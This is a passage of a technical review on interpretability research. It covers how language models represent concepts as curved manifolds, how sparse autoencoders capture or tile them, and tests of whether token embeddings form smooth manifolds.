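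The surface z = xy shows how this can happen. Its height is zero along both the x-axis and the y-axis, so adding the two curves predicts a flat sheet, but the true height at (1, 1) is 1. The odour formula has a term for this kind of interaction, C₁₂x₁x₂, which the additive rule lacks. A quadratic surface might therefore fit the sheet better, but only if the researcher measured combinations away from the two curves.

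Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the positions of a 5 × 5 grid and gave a language model long sequences of words from random walks over the grid, from which it learned which words were neighbours. They then fitted a smooth sheet through the average activations for the 25 positions. Steering the activations along one direction of the sheet moved the output up or down the grid and left its horizontal position almost unchanged.

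### The gaps between the days

A fitted curve also passes through points that no input produced. Engels and colleagues found a sign that such points might be meaningful on the weekday circle. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented time continuously.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, and found evidence against it. Clock times in the prompt shifted the activation around the circle by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Steering the activation halfway towards the next day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally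 large change outside the plane of the circle, along the direction that separates late from early times, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

Uncertainty between two days does not produce activations in the gaps either. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved towards the centre of the circle as the odds became more even, but it stayed close to the direction of one of the two days. For days two apart, such as Monday and Wednesday, the midpoint between them on the fitted curve lies near Tuesday, which the sentence does not mention.

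The result also depends on the layer at which researchers intervene. When Gupta and colleagues steered around the circle at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. At layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues had worked, the output changed smoothly. Layer 28 is so close to the output that the remaining layers convert positions almost directly into probabilities, which could make the output change smoothly even if the model distinguishes only seven separate days.

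Part of the step-like pattern comes from the output probabilities of the weekday names, although some of it remained when the researchers blocked those words. Weekdays are also unusually discrete. Character counts are better evidence for a continuous curve. Classifiers trained on Claude's activations miss the true count by about five characters on average, so the activations for neighbouring counts must overlap, with no empty gaps between them.

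### How much of the activation the curve describes

A curve obtained by varying one concept describes how the model encodes that concept. It does not describe the shape of the whole activation space, because the fixed prompt and the averaging remove almost all other variation. For example, the 95% that Gurnee and colleagues report is a share of the variance among 150 averages. The individual activations behind each average also vary with everything else that differs between the texts.

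Gupta and colleagues measured these other differences for weekdays by taking nearly 50,000 short excerpts of web text that ended in the name of a day. Activations for the same day typically lay 0.65 times the circle's radius from their average. The researchers then put each of the seven days at the end of every excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven activations, which reduced this distance to 0.23 times the radius. Most of the scatter had come from the preceding text, which moves the whole circle without turning it.

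The odour fit had no such control. Koulakov and colleagues fitted all 144 odorants together, so the largest differences among them shaped the surface. The same approach can miss a concept entirely in a model's activations. In the prompts that combined clock times with weekdays, the first principal component followed the time of day, and the weekday circle appeared only in the second and third. A fit with one coordinate, chosen to explain the most variance, would have captured the time of day but missed the weekday.

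## Many features at once: why one surface cannot describe a whole activation space

A sentence can mention a month, a price and a colour, and a language model has to represent all three along with the sentence's grammar, tone and subject. If each of these has its own concept manifold, the activations as a whole may not lie near any low-dimensional surface.

### Adding manifolds together

Suppose months lie on one circle and weekdays on another, in a plane perpendicular to the first. The activation for "a Tuesday in March" might then be the point for March plus the point for Tuesday. Two angles specify each such sum, so the set of all sums has intrinsic dimension 2, but it spans four dimensions because each circle needs its own plane. Adding more concepts in this way increases both numbers.

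Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call this model an additive mixture of manifolds:

x = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₛ

Here x is the activation, s is the number of concepts present in the input, and each m is a point on one concept's manifold. A model may have many manifolds, but s is small for any one input. If every manifold is a ray (a half-line starting at zero), the formula becomes the sum of directions in the linear representation hypothesis. Mackey and colleagues similarly describe activation space as a sum of nearly perpendicular manifolds, only some of which are rays.

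*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) notes that researchers use "linear" to mean either that every feature has a single direction or that the representation of two features together is the sum of their separate representations. Circles that add together are linear only in the second sense.

Bhalla and colleagues chose the additive model because they could analyse it exactly, and they do not claim that networks obey it. Some quantities do not combine additively. In the experiment with lists of random numbers, adding the separate curves for the mean and the standard deviation gave the wrong sheet. Under the additive model, such a pair would have to count as one concept with a two-dimensional manifold.

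### Sixty-four circles

Suppose an activation space represents 64 independent concepts, each as a circle of radius 1 in its own plane. All the planes are perpendicular, and the values are spread evenly around each circle. An activation then has 128 coordinates, (cos θ₁, sin θ₁, cos θ₂, sin θ₂, …), each with a variance of ½, so the total variance is 64. The activations have an intrinsic dimension of 64 but span 128 dimensions.

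A quadratic surface with two coordinates, like the one fitted to the odour ratings, lies within five flat dimensions. Every direction in this example has the same variance, so any five dimensions contain 5 × ½ = 2.5 of the 64. The surface can therefore account for at most

2.5/64 = 5/128 ≈ 4%

of the variance. With ten coordinates, the limit is 65/128, or 51%. Yet a single angle locates a point on any one of the circles. A researcher who saw only the 4% might conclude that the activations have no curved low-dimensional structure, although they consist of nothing else.

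PCA would not reveal the circles either. Because all directions have equal variance, its components are arbitrary mixtures of many circles, and a plot of two of them would usually look like a round cloud. The 4% limit stays the same if each circle appears in only a small random share of the inputs, because every circle's variance shrinks by the same factor.

When the circles differ in size, the fit describes the largest one. If one circle had 36 times the variance of each of the others, the limit would rise to 38%, but the surface would still describe only one concept out of 64. The odour surface's 56% rules out anything like 64 equal circles in the Atlas ratings, but the ratings could still contain one dominant quality and many smaller ones that the surface misses.

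Averaging can isolate a single circle. If the other 63 concepts vary independently of the month, they contribute the same average to every month, so only the month circle distinguishes the monthly averages. After averaging n random texts per month, the other concepts leave an error with a mean squared length of 63/n, so reducing it to 0.01 takes 6,300 texts per month. A fixed prompt needs far fewer texts because it holds most other concepts constant.

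### Concept shapes in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues recorded activations at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B for sets of texts that mostly varied in one concept. They took the activation at the last token and plotted the first few principal components. These are some of the shapes they describe:

| Concept | Number of texts | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Colour codes | About 900 | Bowl, with hue running around it |
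| Day of the week | 420 | Circle |
| Year | 199 | Helix |
| Temperature | 150 | Line |
| Geographical location | About 4,000 | Branching tree |

To test whether the model uses these shapes, the researchers divided each concept into successive ranges of values and averaged the activations in each range. They then moved an activation in small steps from one average to the next. For a sentence about the temperature outside, the probabilities of next words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly. The later layers must therefore use the subspace that contains the curve. It is less clear whether the curve itself matters, because the experiment did not compare this path with a straight one.

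In a footnote, the researchers describe their use of the word "manifold" as partly convention "and partly hope". They adopt the strict mathematical definition as a working assumption and leave open whether real activations satisfy it. The tree in the table does not satisfy the definition, because a branching point never looks like a piece of a line, however closely one looks.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

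A sparse autoencoder adds up directions from its dictionary in amounts that are never negative and mostly zero. Training favours small errors and few non-zero amounts but does nothing to keep the parts of one circle together.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three possible outcomes. In capture, the autoencoder uses the same few directions for every month, and these span the plane of the month circle. In shattering, each feature responds to one stretch of the circle, such as early summer, and is rarely active with the others. In dilution, several features are active for each month and the sets overlap from month to month, so there are many more features than the plane has dimensions. Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling. All three outcomes can reproduce the circle accurately, so a researcher cannot use a low reconstruction error to tell which has occurred.

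The paper proves that capture is possible under certain conditions. Suppose a manifold spans k dimensions and exactly k dictionary directions span the same subspace. If the autoencoder's error on the manifold is small, and the absolute cosine between any two dictionary directions is below 1/(2k − 1), then those k directions alone reproduce every point on the manifold with an error of similar size. The cosine limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/11 for a curve that spans six dimensions, such as Claude's character-counting curve.

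We can infer little from this theorem about what training produces, because it assumes the dictionary already contains the right k directions. It also replaces the trained encoder with an idealised procedure that picks directions one at a time and can use negative amounts of them. Without negative amounts, representing a circle centred on zero takes at least three directions. Two opposite pairs are a natural solution, but opposite directions have a cosine of −1, which violates the theorem's last condition.

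### A test with known shapes

To see what autoencoders do in practice, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from 48 known shapes in a 128-dimensional space. The shapes were six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, plus slight noise. The autoencoders had 512 directions and could use between 3 and 25 of them for each data point.

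The researchers measured capture by selecting the few directions that best matched a shape and calculating how much of the shape's variance those directions alone accounted for. The score was highest when the autoencoder used about four directions per data point. When it used fewer, unrelated shapes had to share directions, and when it used many more, redundant directions were active for every point.

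Even the best setting cannot have captured all four shapes completely, since four of these shapes together span ten or eleven dimensions on average. The test is also easier in one way than working with a real language model, which probably has far more features than dimensions. The 48 shapes span 126 dimensions in total, so they would just fit into the space without superposition.

### Tiling in Llama's activations

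Bhalla and colleagues then trained autoencoders of five designs on Llama's layer 19 activations. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 directions, and the researchers analysed only the autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance. For the known concepts, the capture score levelled off only when the number of directions used was well above the dimension of each manifold's span. They conclude that these autoencoders dilute the manifolds.

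Individual features responded to short, overlapping stretches of a concept. When the concept was calendar years, some features followed the decade and others followed the last digit, becoming active every ten years. Features differed greatly from one autoencoder to another, but within a single concept the autoencoders agreed closely on how the points were arranged. A feature that appears in only one autoencoder is therefore weak evidence of a unit that the language model itself uses.

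### Grouping features by when they are active

A dictionary does not indicate which of its features belong to the same manifold. Engels and co-workers had grouped features with similar directions, but this can fail for tiled manifolds, because features on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. It can also fail for captured ones, whose directions may be perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which features are active together, using the Ising model from physics:

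p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it is not, and p(s) is the probability of a whole pattern of activity. hᵢ reflects how often feature i is active in general, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between features i and j after accounting for all the other features.

Seven features, one for each day of the week, would have negative links to each other, because a token rarely refers to two days at once. Features that jointly capture a circle would have positive links. Strong links of either sign can therefore identify a group, but dilution produces mixed signs and no clear groups.

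The researchers compared five measures on nine features, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature. The Ising links clearly separated the three groups, as did a simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is. The similarity of directions did not separate them. The method, applied without labels, recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a new group that represents the degree of measurement error in scientific texts.

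The test covered only nine features, chosen with the help of labels. The method is also least reliable under dilution, which occurred in the trained autoencoders. Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of analysis "a workaround, not a solution".

### Whether a larger dictionary helps

Tiling could become worse as dictionaries grow. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as the division of N dictionary features among concepts, to minimise

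Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of inputs that contain concept i, nᵢ is the number of features assigned to it, and Lᵢ is the remaining error. Suppose a concept with a circular manifold occurs in one text in ten, and one more tile would reduce its error by 0.01. The average gain is 0.001. A first feature for a concept that occurs in one text in 10,000 reduces the error by at most 1, for an average gain of 0.0001. The extra tile is worth ten times as much, so the rare concept gets no feature.

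The researchers assume that the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to i^−(1+α) and that the error in representing a manifold with n features falls as n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to N, the number of features in the dictionary. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, making the dictionary ten times as large yields only five times as many concepts. In a simulation with one manifold whose error fell slowly, an autoencoder with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts.

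It is unclear whether real autoencoders behave like this, since neither α nor β is known for them. In tests on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the error stopped falling after about two features for each dimension of the span, which is four for a circle. Real concepts may well vary in this way, because a text can express a concept more or less strongly.

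Heavy tiling should also leave many nearly identical directions in a dictionary. Michaud and colleagues found few in published autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. In one autoencoder they examined closely, every feature with a very close neighbour had one that was never active. The dilution in Llama is smaller than in the simulation, so the two sets of results do not conflict.

### Finding one manifold with labels

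A researcher who knows the value of a concept for each input can search for its manifold directly. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, assumes that an activation has the form

x = φ(z) + η

where z is the value of the concept, φ is its manifold, and η contains everything else. An ordinary linear probe looks for a direction along which it can read off z itself. Modell's method also searches for functions of z that a linear readout can predict, by minimising the average of

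(f(z) − w · x − b)²

The function f has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the method penalises it for bending sharply. After finding one function, the method looks for others that are uncorrelated with it. For a circle of months, it should find a cosine and a sine. A second regression then finds the direction uₖ in which the activation moves as each function fₖ changes, and the estimated manifold is

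φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

Unlike the odour fit, which selects whatever varies most, this probe selects whatever varies with the label, so it could pick out one circle among 64 of equal size.

Modell applied the method to Llama 2 7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 and 17,381 places in the United States. Modell held out half of each set for testing. For release dates, the most predictable function was almost the year itself, so an ordinary probe would have found it too. The further functions revealed more detail. After being rotated to make them easier to interpret, the first five functions of time roughly separated the decades, and many of the functions for places picked out individual states. The readouts were far from exact, with R² values of 0.34 to 0.44 for the five rotated functions of time.

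In a steering experiment, Modell added points from a three-dimensional version of the time manifold to the activations for 1,400 titles. This shifted the release years the model gave towards the target years. The effect was strongest at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on the decade of the work, and had disappeared by layer 20. Like the steering in Llama 3.1, the experiment did not include a straight-line comparison, so it does not isolate the effect of the curve's bends.

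The method can find only concepts for which someone has labelled the inputs, and it may need tens of thousands of examples for large models. It also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the text. Release dates probably violate this assumption, since disco songs cluster in the 1970s. A direction for musical genre could then become part of the estimated time manifold.

### Convex regions instead of curves

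A rival hypothesis also treats an activation as a sum, but replaces the curves with convex regions, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, developed it for DINOv2, a vision network trained on unlabelled images. In their Minkowski representation hypothesis, each group of related concepts has a set of landmark points, called archetypes. An activation takes a weighted average of the archetypes in each active group and adds the averages together:

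x = (z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …) + (z′₁a′₁ + z′₂a′₂ + …) + …

The a's are archetypes, and the weights in each bracket are never negative and add up to 1, so each bracket is a weighted average of archetypes. An image patch might be near "rabbit" among animals in the first bracket and near "brown" among colours in the second. The possible averages in one bracket fill a polygon or its higher-dimensional equivalent, with archetypes at the corners.

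Attention is one reason to expect this structure. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors from different tokens, with positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer adds the heads' outputs after a linear transformation. But those vectors change with every image, so this is a reason to expect separate polygons for each image, not a fixed set of archetypes shared by all images.

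Fel and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary. In one comparison, ten archetypes per image reproduced the activations at least as well as a sparse autoencoder. That comparison favours the archetypes if the method chose them separately for each image, because an autoencoder uses the same dictionary for all images.

They also found that straight lines between two activations soon leave the region where data lie, while routes through neighbouring activations stay close to it. Under the hypothesis, activations lie in a sum of convex regions, which is itself convex and so contains every straight line between its points. The result therefore fits the hypothesis only if different activations use different groups of archetypes, or if the data leave large parts of the regions empty. A curved manifold would fit the result without any extra assumption.

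For weekdays, the hypothesis predicts a filled polygon, in which a point halfway between Monday and Thursday is a valid mixture of the two. On a circular manifold, that point is not part of the concept. Activations for sentences that left it unclear which of two days was meant lay inside the circle, but close to the direction of one day rather than halfway between the two, where an even mixture would be.

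Even if the hypothesis is correct, we cannot identify the separate regions from the activations of one layer, because different sets of regions can have the same sum. For example, a regular hexagon is the sum of three line segments and also of two triangles. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to decide between the possible sets.

### Directions as the basic unit

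Some researchers still regard single directions as the basic units. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every embedding is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed set of "atoms", which is close to the strong form of the linear hypothesis. They prove that, if the atoms occur in varied enough combinations, any smaller dictionary that describes every embedding exactly must use at least twice as many directions for some inputs, which would make the atoms the most economical description.

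Their theory predicts that large autoencoders will keep the most common features of small ones. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two text embedding models. About 70% of the directions in the autoencoders with 4,096 features had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in all five larger sizes. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, while principal components from different collections shared at most 15%.

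This stability is good evidence that the features are not arbitrary, but tiling could also produce it. Suppose a small dictionary covers a circle with 12 directions, 30° apart, and a larger one uses 24, 15° apart. Every direction in the small dictionary is then within 7.5° of one in the larger dictionary, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.99.

Peng and colleagues also studied the circles themselves. They measured the activity of 12 month-related features for all 366 dates of the year and applied PCA to these 12 amounts alone, ignoring the features' directions. The amounts still contained the geometric structure of the dates, and the amounts for eight colour features likewise contained that of colours. The researchers chose both sets of features by inspection. Twelve overlapping ranges around a ring would produce a circle in any case, as the seasonal words did in the earlier example,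 so this result is also compatible with both views.

The proof that the atoms are unique requires them to occur in many combinations and strengths. It does not cover features that tile one circle, because a date that strongly activates the January feature leaves the July feature inactive. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* offers another defence, which is that a circle can emerge when a network compresses features that each have one direction. The presence of a circle therefore does not show that the network calculates with it. This objection is fair for a circle that has only been plotted, but not for Claude's counting curve, where changing a point's position changed the model's predictions as expected.

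An experiment could compare the two views by activating features in combinations that do not normally occur. On an evenly spaced circle, January plus April points halfway between February and March. If activating both January and April makes the later layers favour February and March, those layers are using the angle. If the later layers favour January and April, the features are acting as separate units. The result may differ between concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes the linear hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings rather than a universal law.

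### Categories and smooth surfaces in odour data

Autoencoders could divide the shapes in the artificial data into separate pieces, or tiles, even though the shapes were known to be continuous. The ten odour categories of Castro and colleagues, which also come from adding non-negative parts, could likewise be tiles of a continuous surface. This is an inference, because none of the tiling researchers studied odour ratings.

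For example, suppose odorants are evenly spaced along a scale from purely "fruity" to purely "burnt", with purely "woody" in the middle, and each rating rises or falls steadily between these points. Matrix factorisation with three basic profiles reproduces the ratings exactly. Sorting the odorants by their largest weight then puts the first quarter in a fruity category, the middle half in a woody one and the last quarter in a burnt one, although the scale has no gaps. Categories found this way do not refute the continuous surface of Koulakov and colleagues.

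A good fit to a smooth surface does not rule out categories either. Llama's activations for the days of the week form seven groups that lie close to a smooth circle, yet the model appears to treat points between two groups as one day or the other.

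## Where smooth sampling fails: corners, gaps and changing dimension

A method can recover a surface from separate points only if the sampling is smooth, with no gaps, corners or changes of dimension. The surface's maximum curvature and the required density of points both depend on a single number, the reach.

### Reach and the density of points

The reach of a shape is the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the shape has only one nearest point on it. A circle's reach is its radius, because its centre is equally close to every point on the circle. The C-shaped strip of paper has a radius of 10 cm but a reach of only 7 cm, because the point midway between its two ends is 7 cm from both. A shape with reach τ never bends more tightly than a circle of radius τ. A sharp corner has a reach of zero, because points inside the angle can be equally close to both sides no matter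 how near they are to the corner.

Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger (2008), in *Finding the Homology of Submanifolds with High Confidence from Random Samples*, proved how many points are enough. Draw a ball of radius ε around every data point. Suppose ε is less than √(3/5), or about 0.77, times the reach, and every point of the manifold lies within ε/2 of a data point. The merged balls then have the same number of separate parts, loops and cavities as the manifold. On a circle, nine evenly spaced points meet this condition, so twelve months are enough and seven weekdays fall just short. (The condition is stricter than necessary, and balls of a suitable size around seven points also form a ring.)

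Random points leave gaps by chance, so more of them are needed. For 95% confidence, Niyogi and colleagues' formula gives about 175 random points for a circle and about 2,550 for a sphere. These numbers do not depend on the ambient dimension, so a circle in a space of 4,096 activation values needs no more points than a circle on a page. *Minimax Rates for Homology Inference* (2011) extends the result to noisier data, in which some points lie far from the manifold.

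The scaled odour profiles lie on a sphere of radius 1. A surface on that sphere has a reach of at most 1, because the sphere's centre is the same distance from every point on the surface. By the same standard, every smell on the surface would need a tested odorant within 0.39 of it. For comparison, two profiles with no descriptors in common are 1.41 apart.

### Testing whether a manifold exists

The theorem assumes that the points come from a manifold. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, which appeared in a journal in 2016, describes an algorithm that checks this. The user chooses a dimension d, a volume V, a reach τ and a mean squared error ε, and the algorithm returns one of two answers:

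- There is a manifold with volume at most CV, reach at least τ/C and error at most Cε.
- There is no manifold with volume at most V/C, reach at least Cτ and error at most ε/C.

The constant C depends only on d, and the paper does not give its value. At least one of the two answers is always true, but both can be true for borderline data, so the test is informative only when a manifold fits clearly well or clearly badly.

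The number of points needed is of the order of

N ln⁴(N/ε) / ε², where N = V(1/τ^d + 1/(ετ)^(d/2))

For a surface with d = 2, V = 1, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this gives about 200 billion points if the unstated constants equal 1. The number of computing steps grows exponentially with the number of points. The result proves that a test is possible in principle, but nobody could run it on a language model.

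### Why a fit always returns a surface

Fitting algorithms search a family of shapes for the one with the smallest error, and they return a best or nearly best shape even when the data do not lie on a surface. PCA always returns a flat subspace, and the quadratic fit always returns a quadratic sheet.

For example, suppose the points lie along the two lines of a plus sign. The shape is one-dimensional except at the crossing, where it is not a manifold. A quadratic fit with two coordinates accounts for 100% of the variance, because a flat plane contains the plus sign. An analyst might then report a continuous two-dimensional sheet, although the four regions between the arms are empty.

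Shuffling the labels is a partial safeguard. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) measures how well activations match a proposed shape. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the error rose sharply in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with two to three billion parameters, so the method does not force a shape onto unrelated labels. But seven tight clusters arranged around a circle in weekday order would also pass this check.

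### Counting the neighbours of every token

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, looked for direct evidence against a manifold in the embedding tables of four language models. For each token, they counted the other tokens within a radius r and plotted the count against r on log-log axes. On a d-dimensional manifold, the count grows as r^d while r is below the reach, so the plot is a straight line with slope d. A sharp change in slope is evidence against a manifold.

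The slope can change simply because a shape is narrow. On a long strip 2 cm wide, a circle of radius r around a central point covers an area that grows as r² until r reaches 1 cm. Beyond that, the circle extends past both edges, and the slope falls from 2 towards 1. The researchers therefore also tested a broader hypothesis, that the tokens lie on a fibre bundle. A fibre bundle looks locally like a large-scale shape combined with a small-scale one of constant dimension, as the strip combines length with width. They proved that if the tokens lie on a smooth fibre bundle, the slope cannot rise as the radius grows, so a rise is evidence against both hypotheses.

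The plus sign produces such a rise. For a point 1 unit from the crossing, the length of line within radius r is 2r up to r = 1 and 2r + 2√(r² − 1) after that. Between r = 1 and r = 2 it grows from 2 to about 7.5, an average slope of 1.9 instead of 1. At the crossing itself, the length is 4r and the slope stays at 1. The method may therefore detect points near a crossing but miss the crossing itself.

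The researchers rejected a hypothesis for a token when the p-value was below 0.001. (The p-value is the probability of a change at least as large if the hypothesis were true.)

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Fibre bundle rejected, smaller radius | Fibre bundle rejected, larger radius | Median dimension, smaller radius | Median dimension, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 | 389 | 14 |
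| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 | 108 | 5 |

The rejections cover less than 0.15% of each vocabulary, but even one real corner rules out a smooth manifold. The estimated dimension also varies greatly between tokens. At the smaller radii, the middle half of Mistral's estimates runs from 9 to 220. Robinson and colleagues conclude that none of the four vocabularies forms a manifold of constant dimension.

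Many of the rejected tokens begin words or are fragments of words. Several, such as "affect", "monitor" and "wins", have more than one meaning or grammatical role. The fragment "aunder" is part of "launder", which can refer to washing clothes or to hiding the source of money.

### How strong the evidence is

Each vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so testing each one separately at the 0.001 level would produce some false rejections by chance. There would be about 50 each for GPT-2 and Pythia and 32 each for Llemma and Mistral, not far from the actual counts of 68, 54, 33 and 40. The paper describes its p-values as accounting for multiple testing. If that correction covers all the tokens, chance cannot explain the counts. Even if it does not, the smallest p-value in each model remains below 0.01 after multiplication by the number of tokens, which is a strict correction. So there is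 good evidence that each vocabulary has some irregular tokens, but their number is less certain.

A token can be irregular because the surface around it is smooth but tightly bent, rather than because it lies at a corner. The test is valid only for radii below the reach, which the researchers estimated by inspecting the plots for a random sample of tokens, and the true reach may be smaller than their estimate. No finite sample can distinguish a corner from a bend much tighter than the spacing between points, and a quadratic surface would miss both.

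Uneven density can also change the slope. Suppose 100 tokens fill a disc of radius 1 on a plane, and tokens outside the disc are 100 times sparser. The slope is 2 inside the disc, falls almost to zero just outside it and then rises back to nearly 2. This rise would count as evidence against a fibre bundle, even though every token lies on the plane.

The highest estimates are not believable as dimensions. Llemma's median of 4,096 equals its ambient dimension and means that the number of neighbours doubles when the radius grows by 0.017%. With only 32,016 tokens, this indicates that many tokens are almost equally far away, not that the vocabulary fills 4,096 dimensions. Mistral has the same set of tokens but a median of 48, so the result depends heavily on training. By contrast, *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee et al., 2025) used a different measure and found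 that each token's surroundings are similar across models. It also found a range of dimensions, and the lower ones often belonged to tokens in clusters of related meaning.

Treating a vocabulary as a sample is also a problem, because a vocabulary is a complete, finite list. The embedding table has no entry between "Monday" and "Tuesday", and nobody can draw more tokens to see whether a gap fills up. The tests therefore compare the vocabulary with a hypothetical surface that it might have come from. They are still useful as a warning that methods that assume a smooth patch around every token may fail near some tokens.

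### The claim about unstable answers

Robinson and colleagues expect irregular tokens to make a model's answers less stable. If two prompts have the same meaning and only one contains an irregular token, they predict that the answer to that prompt will vary more. Their argument relies on a theorem from *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (2025). It implies that, for almost all possible transformers, a long enough output preserves the shape of the input space, including any corners. The number of output tokens m must satisfy

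2wd/ℓ < m ≤ w

where w is the number of tokens the model can read at once, d is the dimension of a manifold large enough to contain the token embeddings, and ℓ is the ambient dimension. For Mistral, with d = 48 and w and ℓ both 4,096, 97 output tokens are enough. GPT-2 would need 1,038 but can read only 1,024, and Llemma would need 8,193 but can read only 4,096. All four models meet the condition if d comes from the larger radii instead.

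The researchers did not test whether irregular tokens make a model's answers less stable. They leave this to future experiments, and in their conference poster they write only that such tokens "may" cause instability. The theorem does not prove it either, because a network can preserve a corner without magnifying small changes, just as a photograph of a box preserves its corners. An experiment could compare a model's answers to pairs of paraphrases in which only one paraphrase contains an irregular token. The other would need a regular token of similar frequency, since models may handle rare tokens erratically whatever their geometry.

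### Activations in later layers

The embedding table is only the model's starting point. *Chaos in reason* (2026) compares a table of about 150,000 tokens with the paths that activations follow as a model generates text. The two have different correlation dimensions, and the paths pass through states that match no token.

Mabrok accepts that token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis but proposes that the activations of each later layer lie on a smooth, connected manifold. The low measured curvature supports this only weakly, because the sample was so sparse. In the paper's plots, the final-layer activations form well-separated clusters, with activations for uncertain predictions in between. Another map of the same activations shows a parabolic arc, which Mabrok interprets as a one-dimensional backbone, but the horseshoe effect could also produce it.

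*Less is More* (2025) estimated the dimension around individual tokens in context. It applied TwoNN to the 128 nearest neighbours of each of 60,000 final-layer activations from RoBERTa, an older language model. The estimates varied widely, as they did for other models and datasets. Training RoBERTa further on a set of dialogues lowered the average estimate by 1.19 standard deviations for new dialogues of the same kind, but by only about 0.1 for Reddit comments and Wikipedia. Dimension therefore varies among final-layer activations as well as in the embedding table, although uneven density may account for some of the variation.

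One alternative to a manifold is a stratified space, which consists of smooth pieces of different dimensions, with smaller pieces along the edges of larger ones. A solid cube, for example, has a three-dimensional interior, two-dimensional faces, one-dimensional edges and zero-dimensional corners. *The structure of the token space for large language models* (Robinson, Dey and Sweet, 2024) had already described the vocabularies of GPT-2, Llemma and Mistral as stratified spaces. The 2025 paper is more cautious and notes that rejecting a smooth shape does not establish what the true shape is.

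In *Unraveling the Localized Latents*, Li and Sarwate (2025) looked for strata in final-layer activations. They took 500 texts from each of six collections, including film reviews, tweets and news, and trained a model to sort the activations into five groups. They counted the principal components needed to capture 75% of the variance in each group. The counts ranged from 5 to 15 in RoBERTa, 2 to 16 in Llama 3.2 1B and 3 to 12 in a small DeepSeek model.

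This is weak evidence for a stratified space. The researchers fixed the number of groups at five beforehand, and any division of a varied dataset would probably produce groups with different component counts. The number of principal components also measures linear span, not intrinsic dimension. The sorting model gave a second measure of complexity, the average number of dictionary directions used for a group, which does not match the first. In RoBERTa, this average stays between 19.5 and 20.7 across groups, while the component counts vary threefold.

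*Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (2025) applied neighbour counting to a network that plays a coin-collecting game. The local dimension usually rose sharply just before the player reached a coin. The researchers conjecture that strata for different courses of action meet at these moments.

Other researchers now assume less. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) assumes only that a smooth manifold approximates the embeddings within each small neighbourhood, and *Manifold Bandits* (2026) requires only enough local regularity to divide prompts into groups. Assuming smoothness only locally does not fully answer Robinson and colleagues, whose rejections of smoothness concern the neighbourhoods of individual tokens. The evidence on later layers is also limited, because Mabrok, and Li and Sarwate, used only models with about 1.5 billion parameters or fewer.

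### Words with several meanings

The word "mole" can mean a birthmark or a spy. In a table with one vector per word, the vector for "mole" should lie near those of words for both, although those words are mostly unrelated. In *Topology of Word Embeddings*, Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius (2020) argue that even if meanings form a smooth manifold, assigning two meanings to one vector pinches it, joining two distant parts at a point where the resulting space is not a manifold.

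To test this, they took the nearest neighbours of a word, removed the word itself and measured how far the directions to the neighbours split into separate groups. The measure correlated well with the number of meanings a word has. They used embeddings with a single vector per word and expect a weaker effect in models that use context. In a language model, the pinch should be strongest in the embedding table and weaken as later layers separate the meanings.

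A smooth fit would wrongly merge the two sets of neighbours of "mole" into one continuous patch. Methods that measure distance through neighbouring points, such as Isomap, would also find a false shortcut. If "freckle" and "spy" are each 1 unit from "mole", the route between them is only 2 units long, however far apart their meanings are.

### Features that switch on and off

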